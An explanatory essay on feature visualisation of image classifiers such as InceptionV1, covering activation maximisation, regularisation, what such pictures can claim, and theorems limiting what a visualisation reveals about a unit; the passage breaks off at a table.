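# What feature visualisations of neural networks show, and what the interpreter has to assume

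## How a feature visualisation is made

A feature visualisation is an image synthesised to make one chosen part of a neural network respond strongly. Researchers have made such images since 2009, mostly for networks that classify photographs, and they treat them as evidence of what the chosen part responds to. If the image is full of fur, for example, a researcher may label that part a fur detector. How far the image supports the label depends on how the researcher made the image and on the nature of the network.

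### The network

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers (the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel) and outputs a score for each category it can assign. The standard example in this literature is InceptionV1, which *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced as GoogLeNet. It takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and outputs 1000 scores.

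InceptionV1 has 22 layers of computation between its input and output. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. In a convolutional layer, the main kind in InceptionV1, a neuron takes a weighted sum over a small patch of the previous layer's output, adds a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Neurons that apply the same weights at different positions form a channel, so a channel's output is a grid of activations. These are high where some pattern occurs in the image and low elsewhere. One block of layers in the middle of InceptionV1 ends in 512 channels, each a 14 by 14 grid, for a total of about 100,000 neurons. A "unit" is whichever part a researcher chooses to study, whether a neuron, a channel or some combination of them.

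Training sets the weights, using photographs that people have labelled. For InceptionV1, the photographs came from ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they gathered pictures from Flickr and other search engines and had people label each one with one of 1000 object categories. Szegedy and colleagues trained InceptionV1 on about 1.2 million of them. A training program compares the network's scores with the labels, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this until the scores are good. After training, a single network given one crop per photograph left the correct category out of its five highest scores for about 10% of the validation images.

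The labels give meanings only to the 1000 outputs. A channel in a middle layer, such as channel 97, has no label, so anyone who wants to know what it responds to has to investigate after training.

### The search

Training holds the photographs fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualisation holds the weights fixed and changes the image. Write x for the image and f(x) for the activation that the chosen unit has when x is the input. The aim is then to find

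x* = arg max f(x)

where "arg max" means the input at which f is largest (as opposed to the largest value itself), and x* is the image that results. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named this activation maximisation. In a deep network f is far too tangled a function for anyone to solve the problem directly, so a program climbs towards a solution in small steps:

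x ← x + η∇f(x)

The arrow means "replace x by". The gradient, ∇f(x), is a list with one entry for every number in the image, and each entry gives the rate at which the activation rises as that number increases. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. The step size η (eta) sets how far the image moves at each step. The image usually starts as random noise and is updated thousands of times. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2560 steps per image. The process can end at a local maximum, an image that produces a higher activation than all its near neighbours but not the highest possible.

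In a two-pixel example, each pixel lies between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the unit computes f = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂, where x₁ is the left pixel and x₂ the right. The gradient is (0.8, −0.6) everywhere. The program starts from mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5), where the activation is 0.10, and each step adds 0.5 times the gradient. The first step adds 0.4 to the left pixel and subtracts 0.3 from the right, which gives (0.9, 0.2) and an activation of 0.60. The second would give (1.3, −0.1), so the program cuts both values back to the permitted range and arrives at (1, 0), with an activation of 0.80. Further steps change nothing, so the feature visualisation of this unit is a white pixel to the left of a black one.

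Even this search needed a constraint, because without the pixel limits of 0 and 1, every step would add another 0.5 to the activation indefinitely. Another reasonable constraint gives a different result. Erhan and colleagues fixed the image's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) instead of limiting each pixel. With a norm of 1, the best input for the two-pixel unit is (0.8, −0.6), an exact copy of the unit's weights, and the activation is 1.0.

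### Why an unconstrained search gives noise

If the only constraint is that pixels stay in range, the search on a real network finds images with very high activations, but a person can make out little or nothing in them. The images consist of fine speckle and checkerboards, which Olah and colleagues call "a kind of neural network optical illusion". These patterns are known as high-frequency noise because the values change sharply from one pixel to the next.

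This noise arises partly because the image has so many pixels. Take an invented unit that computes a weighted sum of all 150,528 input numbers, with each weight either 0.01 or -0.01. Shifting every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the activation is close to invisible, yet it raises the activation by about 15. These tiny changes need not form any shape, and gradient ascent makes them because together they raise the activation fastest. The architecture also contributes. InceptionV1 has layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones to shrink the grid, and Olah and colleagues found that such layers imprint checkerboard patterns on the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands why the noise forms. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out that natural images consist mostly of low-frequency content, so a search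 that follows the raw gradient soon produces images unlike photographs. Researchers connect the noise with adversarial examples, which are photographs with small, often imperceptible changes that make a network misclassify them. The same kind of gradient steps can produce both.

The noise does activate the unit. It simply tells a human viewer next to nothing, and so people who want a legible picture change the problem:

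x* = arg max [f(x) − λR(x)]

Here R is a regulariser, a function that is large for images of an unwanted kind, and λ sets its weight. In the two-pixel case, if R is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ is 0.5, the search now ends at (0.8, 0) with an activation of 0.64. The left pixel is light grey instead of white, and the unit's activation is lower than it could be. Other forms of regularisation penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, shift and rotate the image between steps, or restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce. All legible feature visualisations of deep networks come from a constrained search of this kind, so their appearance depends on the constraint as well as on the unit.

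### What can be visualised

The method applies to many targets because f can be any number that the network computes. For a single neuron, f is the activation at one position of one channel, and the image tends to show one pattern in one place. For a channel, f is the sum or average over the whole grid, and the pattern may recur all over the image. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* are of channels. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives a practical reason for this choice: networks often have millions of neurons, whereas InceptionV1 has a little over 5000 channels in its nine main blocks.

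A researcher can also maximise a weighted combination of channels, which is a direction in a layer's activation space. Olah and colleagues added a channel for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. They also tried random directions, and the resulting images often looked interpretable, though less often than those for single channels. Reversing the sign of the target produces an image that lowers the activation. *Learned Features* reproduces an example from InceptionV1 in which wheels activate a neuron most, while the image that lowers its activation contains something like eyes.

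When visualising a class, it is safer to maximise its score than its probability. The last step of a classifier, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, so a class's probability can rise because the other scores fall. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second score to −3 raises that probability to 0.99, though the image contains no more of the first class than before. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the score for this reason, and found that maximising the probability gave less distinct images. Olah and colleagues found the same but were less sure of the explanation, suggesting that it might just be harder to optimise through the softmax.

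### Dataset examples and saliency maps

Two other kinds of picture appear next to feature visualisations in papers, and readers can confuse them.

A dataset example is an existing image that activates the unit strongly. To find examples, a researcher runs photographs through the network and keeps those with the highest activations. Erhan and colleagues considered this method first, but saw that they would have to decide how many images to keep, what those images have in common and which part of each one matters. *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball. The channel may respond to the dog, the ball or both. A synthesised image can separate the two, because nothing in the search favours drawing a ball unless the ball raises the activation. Olah and colleagues give this as the main argument for synthesis. They concede that a collection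 of photographs can show the whole range from weak to strong activation, while the search normally returns one extreme case.

A saliency map marks the pixels in a particular photograph that most affect an output. Simonyan and colleagues, who introduced one version in the same paper as their class images, computed the gradient of a class score at the photograph and displayed the absolute values of its entries as a map. This takes one backward pass and leaves the photograph unchanged. For the two-pixel unit, the saliency map is (0.8, 0.6), which shows that both pixels matter, the left one more. The feature visualisation is (1, 0), which shows that the left pixel should be bright and the right one dark. In a real network the gradient differs between photographs, so a saliency map concerns one input, whereas a feature visualisation is not tied to any particular input. Some older papers use "feature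 visualization" to mean saliency maps.

### From 2009 to 2017

Erhan and colleagues wanted to compare what different deep architectures learn. Error rates could not show this, and at the time people mostly displayed the weights of the first layer only. They worked with small networks that had learned without labels from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12. For units in the second and third layers, they found gratings, corners and fragments resembling digits. They ran the search from nine random starting points per unit and were surprised that most runs led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the unit they came from. They concluded that displaying the pattern "provides a good characterization of what the unit does". However, on patches of 20 by 20 pixels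 the runs no longer agreed, and they suspected that the method had worked because the data were simple. They hoped to compare units in the higher layers with the features that neuroscientists attribute to the visual cortex.

Simonyan and colleagues extended the method to a network trained on ImageNet to visualise its classes. The labels told them which output stood for which category, and they hoped each image would show the network's learned notion of the class. Their only regulariser was a simple penalty on the squared pixel values. A charitable viewer can recognise the objects in the results, and a single image shows different aspects of an object's appearance. Two years later, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) noted that people could hardly recognise the earlier images, and combined several new regularisers to make clearer ones. The researchers also released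 their software, hoping that people would build up intuitions by using it.

By 2017 the images had improved a good deal. Olah and colleagues published images for every channel of InceptionV1, and many are recognisable at a glance as textures, eyes, fur or buildings. They also had a larger aim, which was to follow how the network builds up from edges in the early layers to objects in the late ones, and to learn what they called what each part is "looking for". But they wrote that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and they reported units that respond to several unrelated things, such as one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

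### Where researchers use it now

In 2025 and 2026 the method is a routine tool for vision models. Zhu and Cangelosi applied it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that splits the image into patches and relates them all to one another. For the class "ladybug" all four networks produced red-and-black spotted patterns, though the transformer's images were more diffuse. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses feature visualisation as an intermediate step. It identifies the neurons that contributed to a classifier's decision and synthesises one image that maximises the sum of their activations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still lists "fooling" inputs as the problem to solve, and warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases.

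Feature visualisation can also be applied to directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a layer's activations in a few active directions. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) maximised one such direction in an image classifier, and the picture went from noise to circular shapes to something with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does the same for a network that processes images of patients' neurons. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) note in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that researchers usually interpret these directions from dataset examples instead, using the image patches that activate them most.

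Erhan and colleagues had hoped for a comparison with the brain, and neuroscientists now make one in a different form. They train models to predict brain activity from images and then search for the image that maximises the prediction. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, did this with a model of human brain scans. For the early visual areas they obtained small oriented edges, and for the fusiform face area, which responds preferentially to faces, they obtained eyes, noses and jaw outlines in all five runs. In their main figure they replaced one of those five images with the clearest face their procedure had ever produced, which makes the results look slightly better than they were. The best synthesised image had a predicted activation of 0.34 in the face area, against 0.08 for a photograph of a face, although it looks much less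 like a face than the photograph does. Bladon and Bent interpret this as the search finding an image that activates the model more strongly than photographs can, and they do not claim that the model treats the image as a face in any ordinary sense.

Both numbers are predictions, and no one showed the image to a person in a scanner. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) observes that such methods are only as good as the model's fidelity to the neurons it stands in for. The evidence is better for single neurons. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites several earlier studies in which experimenters showed the synthesised images to living animals and confirmed that the neurons responded strongly. This check is very easy with an artificial network, since anyone who has the weights can feed the finished image back in and read off the activation.

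## Stating what the picture is supposed to show

Feeding a finished image back into the network shows only how strongly that image activates the unit. Researchers usually go on to describe what the unit looks for, detects or represents, and that description can be wrong even when the activation is measured correctly. To judge the description, a reader needs to know its accuracy condition, meaning what would have to be true for it to be correct. The sentence "It is raining in Leeds" has a clear accuracy condition, but a picture of something like fur, labelled only with a layer name and a channel number, does not obviously have one.

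### What researchers have claimed

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues collected statements about what feature visualisations are for. They are critics of the method and wanted to show how much its users expect of it, so the list leans towards ambitious statements, though it includes some cautious ones. Erhan and colleagues, for instance, wrote in 2009 that a maximising pattern "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", but doubted that researchers would still find anything so simple for higher layers as images got larger.

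Later statements are bolder. *Feature Visualization* promises to show how the network "builds up its understanding of images", as well as what a part of the network is "looking for". In 2018 Olah and several co-authors asked what each neuron detects and answered with what they called a semantic dictionary, which pairs each neuron's activation with that neuron's feature visualisation and sorts the pairs by activation strength.

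A unit that computes a weighted sum has no goal, so it can't literally be "looking for" anything. The phrase must be shorthand, and it could stand for quite different claims. Five of them cover most of what the quoted statements could mean.

The activation claim is that a particular image produces a particular activation in a particular unit. For the two-pixel unit, whose activation is 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂, the claim is that the white-and-black picture (1, 0) gives 0.80. This is true of the pixel values that the search produced, but it may not hold for the picture on a reader's screen. If a publisher shrinks the two pixels to a single average grey, the copy is equivalent to (0.5, 0.5), which gives an activation of 0.10.

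The optimum claim adds that no image the search could reach under the stated constraints activates the unit more. Suppose the activation is instead the larger of two sums, 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ and 0.9x₂ − 0.9x₁. A search that starts from mid-grey climbs to (1, 0) as before and stops at an activation of 0.80. A search that starts with a dark left pixel and a bright right one climbs to (0, 1), where the activation is 0.90. The optimum claim about (1, 0) is therefore false, although the activation of 0.80 is correct.

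The response claim concerns natural images, which the network was trained to handle. It is that images with a certain property activate the unit, and that images without the property activate it less. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness. If both pixels always have the same brightness b, the activation of the original two-pixel unit is 0.8b − 0.6b = 0.2b. On such photographs the unit's activation depends only on brightness, although its feature visualisation suggests that it responds to contrast.

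Geirhos and colleagues showed in a full-sized network that a unit's picture can differ from what the unit responds to in photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 so that one unit responds to feathers in photographs, but a search on that unit produces a picture of a donut. They then did the same across the last layer, so that each unit's picture belonged to some other unit. The network's first choice was still correct for 68.7% of the validation photographs, down from 69.1%. Because they altered the network to produce these mismatches, the result doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary networks.

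The content claim is that the unit detects or represents the property. This goes further than the response claim, because a property can accompany whatever the unit detects without being it. *Feature Visualization* gives an example, channel 143 of a middle layer of InceptionV1. A single synthesised image shows eyes and only downward curves, which suggests the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then synthesised several images together, with an extra term in the objective that favours images unlike one another. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they revised their description to fur texture. Photographs broadly supported this, though one that activated the channel showed a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. The channel's response to the spoon is an error if the channel represents fur, but not if it represents a certain texture and colour. The activations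 are the same on both descriptions, so choosing between them requires a theory of what makes a unit represent something.

The use claim is that the network's output depends on the information the unit carries about the property. A channel might always respond to fur but have a weight of zero in every later layer, so that deleting it would not change the output.

Some of the critics whom Geirhos and colleagues quote had already distinguished these claims in different terms. Leavitt and Morcos warn that people assume the picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour (a response claim) and that the neuron is responsible for a definite part of the task (a use claim). They also warn against treating one neuron's behaviour as representative of the whole network's, an assumption that goes beyond all five claims. Kriegeskorte worries instead that the meaningful selectivity might lie in combinations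 of units. A content claim about a single neuron could then be false because it is about the wrong part of the network.

Each claim has its own accuracy condition and its own way of failing:

| Claim | Accurate if | A case in which it is false | Wording that suggests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Running this exact image through the network gives the unit the stated activation | A publisher shrinks the image, and the copy gives a much lower activation | what input "would cause a certain behavior" |
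| Optimum | Under the stated constraints, no image that the search could reach activates the unit more | The search stops at 0.80, while another starting point leads to 0.90 | a pattern to which the unit responds "maximally" |
| Response | Natural images with the property activate the unit more than natural images without it | The picture shows a donut, while the unit responds to photographs of feathers | "what a unit is doing" |
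| Content | The unit detects or represents the property itself, and not something that accompanies it | A researcher labels a channel "dog head", while it detects the texture of fur | what a neuron "detects"; what a model is "looking for" |
| Use | The network's output depends on the unit's carrying information about the property | Every later layer gives the unit a weight of zero | how the network "builds up its understanding" |

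The claim in one row can be true even if the claim in the row above or below it is false. For example, a unit may well respond to feathers even though the search on it stopped at a local maximum. The sorting in the last column is also open to dispute, since "what a unit is doing" could refer to anything from the response claim to the use claim.

Geirhos and colleagues hold the method to a much stricter standard than a response claim about a single property. They say that someone who understands a unit through its feature visualisation should be able to predict its activation for any new image, whether exactly, approximately, or only as nearer the unit's maximum or its minimum. They prove that, for networks in general, the visualisation cannot guarantee even the weakest of these predictions.

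They also define an unreliable visualisation method, but their wording and their formula differ. In words, a method is unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant data, which means that something other than the behaviour is shaping the picture. The formula instead describes two units that share a picture but behave differently, so nobody can recover the behaviour from the picture. The added circuit shows both faults, because its unit shares its behaviour with a feather unit and its picture with a donut unit.

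### What a picture contains before anyone interprets it

Philosophers have long argued about what makes a picture accurate, mostly using photographs, drawings, maps and diagrams as examples. They did not extend their theories to feature visualisations, and some of the theories fit these images better than others.

John Haugeland separated what a picture itself represents from what a knowledgeable viewer adds. Roth, in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, quotes his example of a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background. Haugeland thought the silhouette's "skeletal content" was only a pattern of light and dark from some perspective, not the fact that the Earth is round. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence "the Earth is round" would still be true, but the silhouette would no longer fit. To get from the pattern to the sentence, a viewer uses knowledge of which objects normally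 produce such patterns. John Kulvicki similarly distinguishes a picture's bare-bones content, roughly the spatial pattern that a scene has to fit, from its fleshed-out content, which includes the ordinary objects that people see in it.

One commenter on Roth's post replied that pictures and sentences lie on a continuum rather than differing in kind, and that a picture is hard to translate into a sentence only because it always shows too many facts at once. The practical result for a feature visualisation is much the same on either view. To replace the picture with the words "fur detector", the interpreter has to choose one of the many things it shows.

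The bare-bones content of a feature visualisation is a pattern of colours. An interpreter can flesh this out into fur, or the top of a dog's head, but neither the colours nor the fur depicts the unit, which is a computation inside the network. Haugeland's distinction between recording and representing also applies here. A photograph of a page of writing records the text, and a viewer may be able to read it, but the photograph represents marks on paper. Similarly, a feature visualisation records the outcome of a search, and an interpreter may be able to recover facts about the unit from it, but the image does not depict those facts. The interpreter therefore fleshes out the picture twice, first from colours to fur and then from fur to a unit that responds to fur. The first step requires only general knowledge of the world, while the second requires knowledge of the network and the search procedure.

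Kulvicki's *Knowing with images* offers a possible reason why people tend not to notice that there are two steps. It argues that images are distinctive in making information at many levels of abstraction immediately available. In one glance at a photograph, a viewer can see a brown curve, a patch of fur and a dog. This causes no problem, because all three were there if the photograph is accurate. But a unit may respond at only one of these levels, and the visualisation does not show which one. A sensible person could therefore look at the first image for channel 143 and think of dogs' heads.

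In *Beyond Resemblance*, Greenberg (2013) also distinguishes what a picture refers to from whether it is accurate. He imagines attending a meeting with President Obama and drawing it twice, once the next day and once a week later, when he remembers it poorly and gives the president long spiky hair. Both drawings refer to the same meeting, but only the first is accurate. A picture can be accurate without being realistic, since an architect's line drawing can be perfectly accurate even though nobody would mistake it for the real thing. Accuracy also depends on the system of depiction, the rules that relate pictures of a given kind to the scenes they show. For example, a black-and-white drawing does not misrepresent the colour of a suit, and a slightly wobbly line does not depict a wobbly chin.

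Greenberg limits his account to photographs and perspective drawings of particular scenes, setting aside graphs and pie charts. A feature visualisation looks like one of these pictures, but it was not made from a scene. If his theory still applies, the reference is easy to identify because the caption names the unit. The system of depiction would be the objective together with the constraints, and it would also determine which variations in the image don't affect what it depicts. When the objective is a channel's average activation over its whole grid, moving a pattern slightly to the left leaves the average almost unchanged, so a reader can learn almost nothing about the channel from the pattern's position. When the objective is the activation of a single neuron at one position in the grid, the pattern's position matters, because a pattern outside the area that feeds the neuron cannot affect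 it.

### Letting the procedure fix the content

A photograph's content depends on optics, whatever the photographer believes. Similarly, a feature visualisation program given the same network, objective, constraints, starting noise and number of steps returns the same image, whoever runs it and whatever they hope to find. So the procedure alone arguably gives the picture a determinate content, as projection does for a perspective drawing. In later work, Greenberg recasts the link between projection and depiction as an explicit rule that constrains the conditions under which each picture is accurate. A corresponding rule for feature visualisations might be that a picture is accurate of a unit if running the stated procedure on that unit would return the picture.

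This gives the picture content, even though it sounds circular. The content is easy to work out for units that compute a weighted sum of two pixels, ax₁ + bx₂. If the only constraint is that pixels stay between 0 and 1, the search from mid-grey ends at (1, 0) for every unit with a positive a and a negative b. We can therefore infer the signs of the two weights from the picture (1, 0), but nothing about their size.

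Other constraints let a reader learn more from the picture. If a researcher fixes the norm at 1 instead, a reader can recover the ratio of the weights as well as their signs. If the researcher keeps the pixel limits and subtracts half the sum of the squared pixel values from the objective, the brightness of the left pixel equals the left weight, as long as that weight is between 0 and 1. A black right pixel shows only that the right weight is not positive. In all three cases the picture gives exact but limited information about the weights, and a reader would not guess what that information is just by looking at the picture.

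For a deep network, no one can state the content so neatly. The content would be whatever is common to all the units for which the procedure would return this image, and those units may have little in common that a person would care about. The feather unit built by Geirhos and colleagues belongs in the same group as an ordinary donut unit. Under the procedural rule the donut picture is accurate for both, so "responds to photographs of donuts" cannot be part of its content. A picture would be inaccurate only if a researcher attached it to the wrong unit, misreported the procedure or damaged the file. Because nearly every picture meets this standard, it is little help to a reader who wants to know whether channel 143 detects fur.

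There is reason to doubt that the parts of an image contribute to its content as words contribute to a sentence, with an eye meaning one thing and a curve another. Hopkins (2023) examines Kulvicki's semantics for basic pictorial content and argues that even in ordinary pictures, features do not contribute to content in the systematic way that such a theory needs. Feature visualisations give a further reason for doubt, because Olah and colleagues report that the extra term which makes a set of images differ can itself cause unrelated details, such as eyes, to appear. An eye in one of those images may therefore reflect the unit, or may be there only because it makes that image unlike the others.

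### Stating a key

If the procedure doesn't fully determine what a picture shows, somebody has to supply the rest. The idea that what a picture shows depends largely on convention has a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts resemblance theories, commonly traced to Plato, with Nelson Goodman's view that depiction is purely a matter of convention. Laura Perini drew on Goodman in *The Truth in Pictures* (2005) to argue that scientific figures can be true or false. She thought this mattered because scientists use figures in arguments, and a figure that could not be true or false could not support a conclusion.

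Roman Frigg and James Nguyen's account of scientific models in *Modelling Nature* (2020) shows the role of the convention. A model stands for a target and displays certain properties. A key converts those properties into others, which the scientist ascribes to the target. On a road map, the key converts centimetres of paper into kilometres of ground. A key also specifies which properties to disregard, such as the colour of a country on a political map.

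The two-pixel unit, with weights 0.8 and −0.6, shows how much can depend on the key. A reader who sees the picture (1, 0) and believes that the researcher fixed the norm will take the picture to be a positive multiple of the weights, and so wrongly conclude that the right pixel has a weight of zero. A reader who knows that the researcher only limited the pixels will correctly conclude that the right weight is negative. The same picture of the same unit is therefore accurate under one key and inaccurate under the other. This fits Greenberg's view that accuracy depends on a system.

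A key for a channel of a real network might be that if a pattern fills the picture, natural images containing that pattern activate the channel more than those that do not. The pattern's position in the frame and number of repetitions do not matter. Read with this key, the donut picture represents a definite but false claim about the feather unit, whereas under the procedural rule the same picture was accurate. The key is therefore better for finding errors.

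A key makes a claim definite but no more likely to be true, and a researcher can write a different key under which the picture supports a content claim, or almost anything else. With this key, a person must also decide which pattern fills the picture, and the same image may contain a brown curve, fur and a dog's head. A researcher who decides only after looking at the photographs that activate the channel is almost certain to be right. The key provides a stronger test if the researcher writes down both the pattern and the population of images before looking at the photographs.

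A more basic objection is that the key seems to make the picture redundant. Once someone has written that photographs of fur activate channel 143 more than photographs without fur, anyone can test that claim without using the synthesised image.

### Treating the picture as a source of hypotheses

Some people would welcome that objection because they think a feature visualisation suggests ideas about a unit and is not itself accurate or inaccurate. A chemist may get a good idea from a dream, and nobody asks whether the dream was accurate. Geirhos and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend using feature visualisations for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples.

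The work on channel 143 fits this description well. One image suggested dogs' heads, further images suggested fur, and Olah and colleagues used photographs to test these guesses. The mistaken guess about dogs' heads did little harm because they had not treated the image as proof. The view also requires no theory of pictorial content, since if a picture leads to a bad guess, it is enough to say that the guess is false and the picture was unhelpful.

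This seems sound as advice, but it leaves out too much as a description of what the pictures mean. For one thing, anyone who prints an image as a feature visualisation of a unit still implies that the image strongly activates that unit. Running the network can refute that claim, and there is no comparable check for a dream.

Researchers also do not always turn the picture into a hypothesis. A semantic dictionary uses feature visualisations in place of words. A reader sees a neuron's picture next to a number showing that the neuron is highly active for a photograph, and concludes that the network has detected floppy ears. The reader now believes that this neuron detects floppy ears, but nobody has stated that claim so that it can be tested. If pictures have no accuracy conditions, nothing in the dictionary can be wrong, which is hard to accept. It seems more natural to say that the dictionary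 relies on an unstated key for interpreting its pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues object to accepting what a picture appears to show without independent evidence. One can follow that advice and still hold that the picture has an accuracy condition. They write of networks that "show misleading" images, and a picture can mislead only somebody who takes it to convey something.

### Treating the picture as an illustration

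One can also doubt that a picture can show a unit's behaviour at all, since a unit only computes one number from others. An image optimised solely to activate the unit looks like speckled noise. Researchers add constraints to make the image legible, and each one moves it a little away from what most activates the unit and towards what people can recognise. When the constraint is a learned prior, such as a generative model that can produce only realistic images, *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior. On this view, the legible picture is like an artist's impression of something non-visual, and it shows less of the unit as it becomes more photographic.

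Brain scans are the nearest precedent for feature visualisations. Adina Roskies, in *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?* (2007), observes that people find brain images compelling partly because they look like photographs of brain activity, and argues that the likeness is misleading. The coloured patches in a typical functional scan come from magnetic signals that depend on the oxygen in the blood. Analysts correct the signals, compare them between two tasks, apply a statistical threshold and choose the colours. Inferring what a brain region does from a coloured patch takes a long series of steps that the image doesn't show.

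Readers can make the same mistake with a feature visualisation, perhaps more easily, because it shows recognisable fur and eyes, while the scan shows only patches. Brain researchers have to infer the activity of neurons from blood flow, but the computer running an artificial network gives a unit's activation directly. The interpreter of a feature visualisation has to make later inferences, first from one synthetic image to thousands of photographs, and then from those photographs to a property that the unit detects.

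The comparison also shows that a picture can be accurate even when its subject has no visual appearance. Blood oxygen has none either, but a scan with a key to its colours can still be right or wrong about where the signal exceeded the threshold. Calling a picture an illustration doesn't exempt it from being correct. Greenberg points out that a drawing can accurately show a building that nobody has built yet.

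The argument about legibility is right that constraints change the picture and lower the activation somewhat, but a researcher can measure that loss, which no one can do with an artist's impression of a dinosaur. The argument also depends on the unconstrained image being the faithful one. If the only constraint is that pixels stay in range, the image is faithful to the optimum claim. But a response claim is about photographs, and speckle is a poor guide to how a unit responds to them. *Feature Visualization* describes the choice of constraints as a trade-off. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but have less connection to real use, while strong ones give realistic images but bring the misleading correlations back. A more legible picture can therefore be a better guide to what the unit does with photographs, even if it shows less accurately what activates the unit most.

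Olah and colleagues seem to have the second of these in mind when they write that a long enough search, though noisy, tends to reveal some of what the neuron "genuinely detects". The noise really does score highly on the measure that the search maximises, and may be the best input there is, so "genuinely" makes sense only if they are already thinking of the inputs that the network receives in practice. They are therefore assuming a way to read the picture, which a caption could state. The caption for channel 143 would give the layer and channel, the objective and the constraints. It would also state that the fur-like texture counts and its position does not, and predict that photographs with such a texture activate the channel more than photographs without it. A few hundred photographs of furry animals that left the channel inactive would refute that prediction, but a single spoon that activated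 it would not.

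## What the picture alone tells you about the unit

The caption suggested for channel 143 includes a prediction about photographs that does not come from the picture. A feature visualisation is one input to the unit, and the activation it produces is one value of a function defined for every possible image. To say anything about the other images, an interpreter has to know more about the function. Geirhos and colleagues worked out how much more the interpreter has to know, and in most cases it is a great deal.

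### Two units with the same picture

Suppose a unit's only input is x, the brightness of a one-pixel image, which ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The unit's activation also lies between 0 and 1. One search finds the highest activation, 1, at x = 1, and a second finds the lowest, 0, at x = 0. The feature visualisation is a white pixel, and most people would say the unit responds to brightness.

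Both of these functions fit what the searches found:

f(x) = x¹⁰

g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

At mid-grey, x = 0.5, the first unit's activation f is 0.001 and the second's, g, is 0.999. The first unit stays almost inactive until the pixel is nearly white, while the second is almost fully active unless the pixel is nearly black. For 87% of the possible brightnesses, the first unit is nearer its minimum and the second is nearer its maximum. "Responds to brightness" is loosely true of both units, but it doesn't tell the reader how either responds to a grey pixel.

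The interpreter in this example has more information than interpreters usually do. Papers often print only the maximising image, without the minimising image or either activation. Geirhos and colleagues also assume that both searches succeed perfectly, whereas a real search may stop at a local maximum, which is all that Zhu and Cangelosi expect of gradient ascent. An interpreter with only part of this information cannot do anything that is impossible with all of it.

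### The theorems

In their set-up, an image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and an activation is a number between 0 and 1. The feature visualisation of a unit with function f consists of four items:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

x_min and x_max are the images with the lowest and highest activations, and f_min and f_max are those activations. A decoder, D, is any rule that turns these four items into a predicted activation for every other image. It could be a formula, a program or a person's judgement, because the theorems don't depend on how it works. Its error is the largest gap, over all images, between the predicted activation and the real one.

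Proposition 1 concerns a decoder that always predicts the midpoint of the unit's activation range, (f_min + f_max)/2, regardless of the two images. No activation lies outside the range, so this prediction is never wrong by more than half the range. For the one-pixel unit, the prediction is always 0.5 and the error is at most 0.5.

Under Theorem 1, no decoder is guaranteed to do better. For any decoder and any unit, there is a unit of the same class, with exactly the same feature visualisation, for which the decoder errs by at least half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove this by constructing two functions. In the one-pixel case, the first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 their values are 0 and 1. The decoder receives the same four items for both functions, so it has to give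 the same answer, which is off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

These bent lines are very simple functions. A neuron of the kind found in InceptionV1 computes the first by taking 2x − 1 and outputting zero if the result is negative. The second needs one such neuron and a constant. The theorem therefore holds for neural networks, and also for two much narrower classes that contain both lines: functions made of straight pieces, and functions that never decrease.

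In Theorem 2, the decoder only has to determine whether an image's activation is nearer the unit's maximum or its minimum. It still fails on one of the bent lines, because at x = 0.5 one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. In general, for any decoder and any unit whose activation varies, there is a unit with the same visualisation for which the decoder gives a wrong answer. The proof requires only one wrong answer, so a decoder that failed on one image in a billion would count as unreliable. In the example with x¹⁰, however, the two units disagree over most of the range.

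Neither theorem implies that every prediction from a picture fails. A decoder could happen to return exactly the right function for the unit in question, and no proof could exclude that. The theorems deny a guarantee, and Geirhos and colleagues go on to ask which extra knowledge about the unit would restore it:

| What the interpreter knows about the unit | Guaranteed to predict activations, exactly or closely? | Guaranteed to tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
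|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
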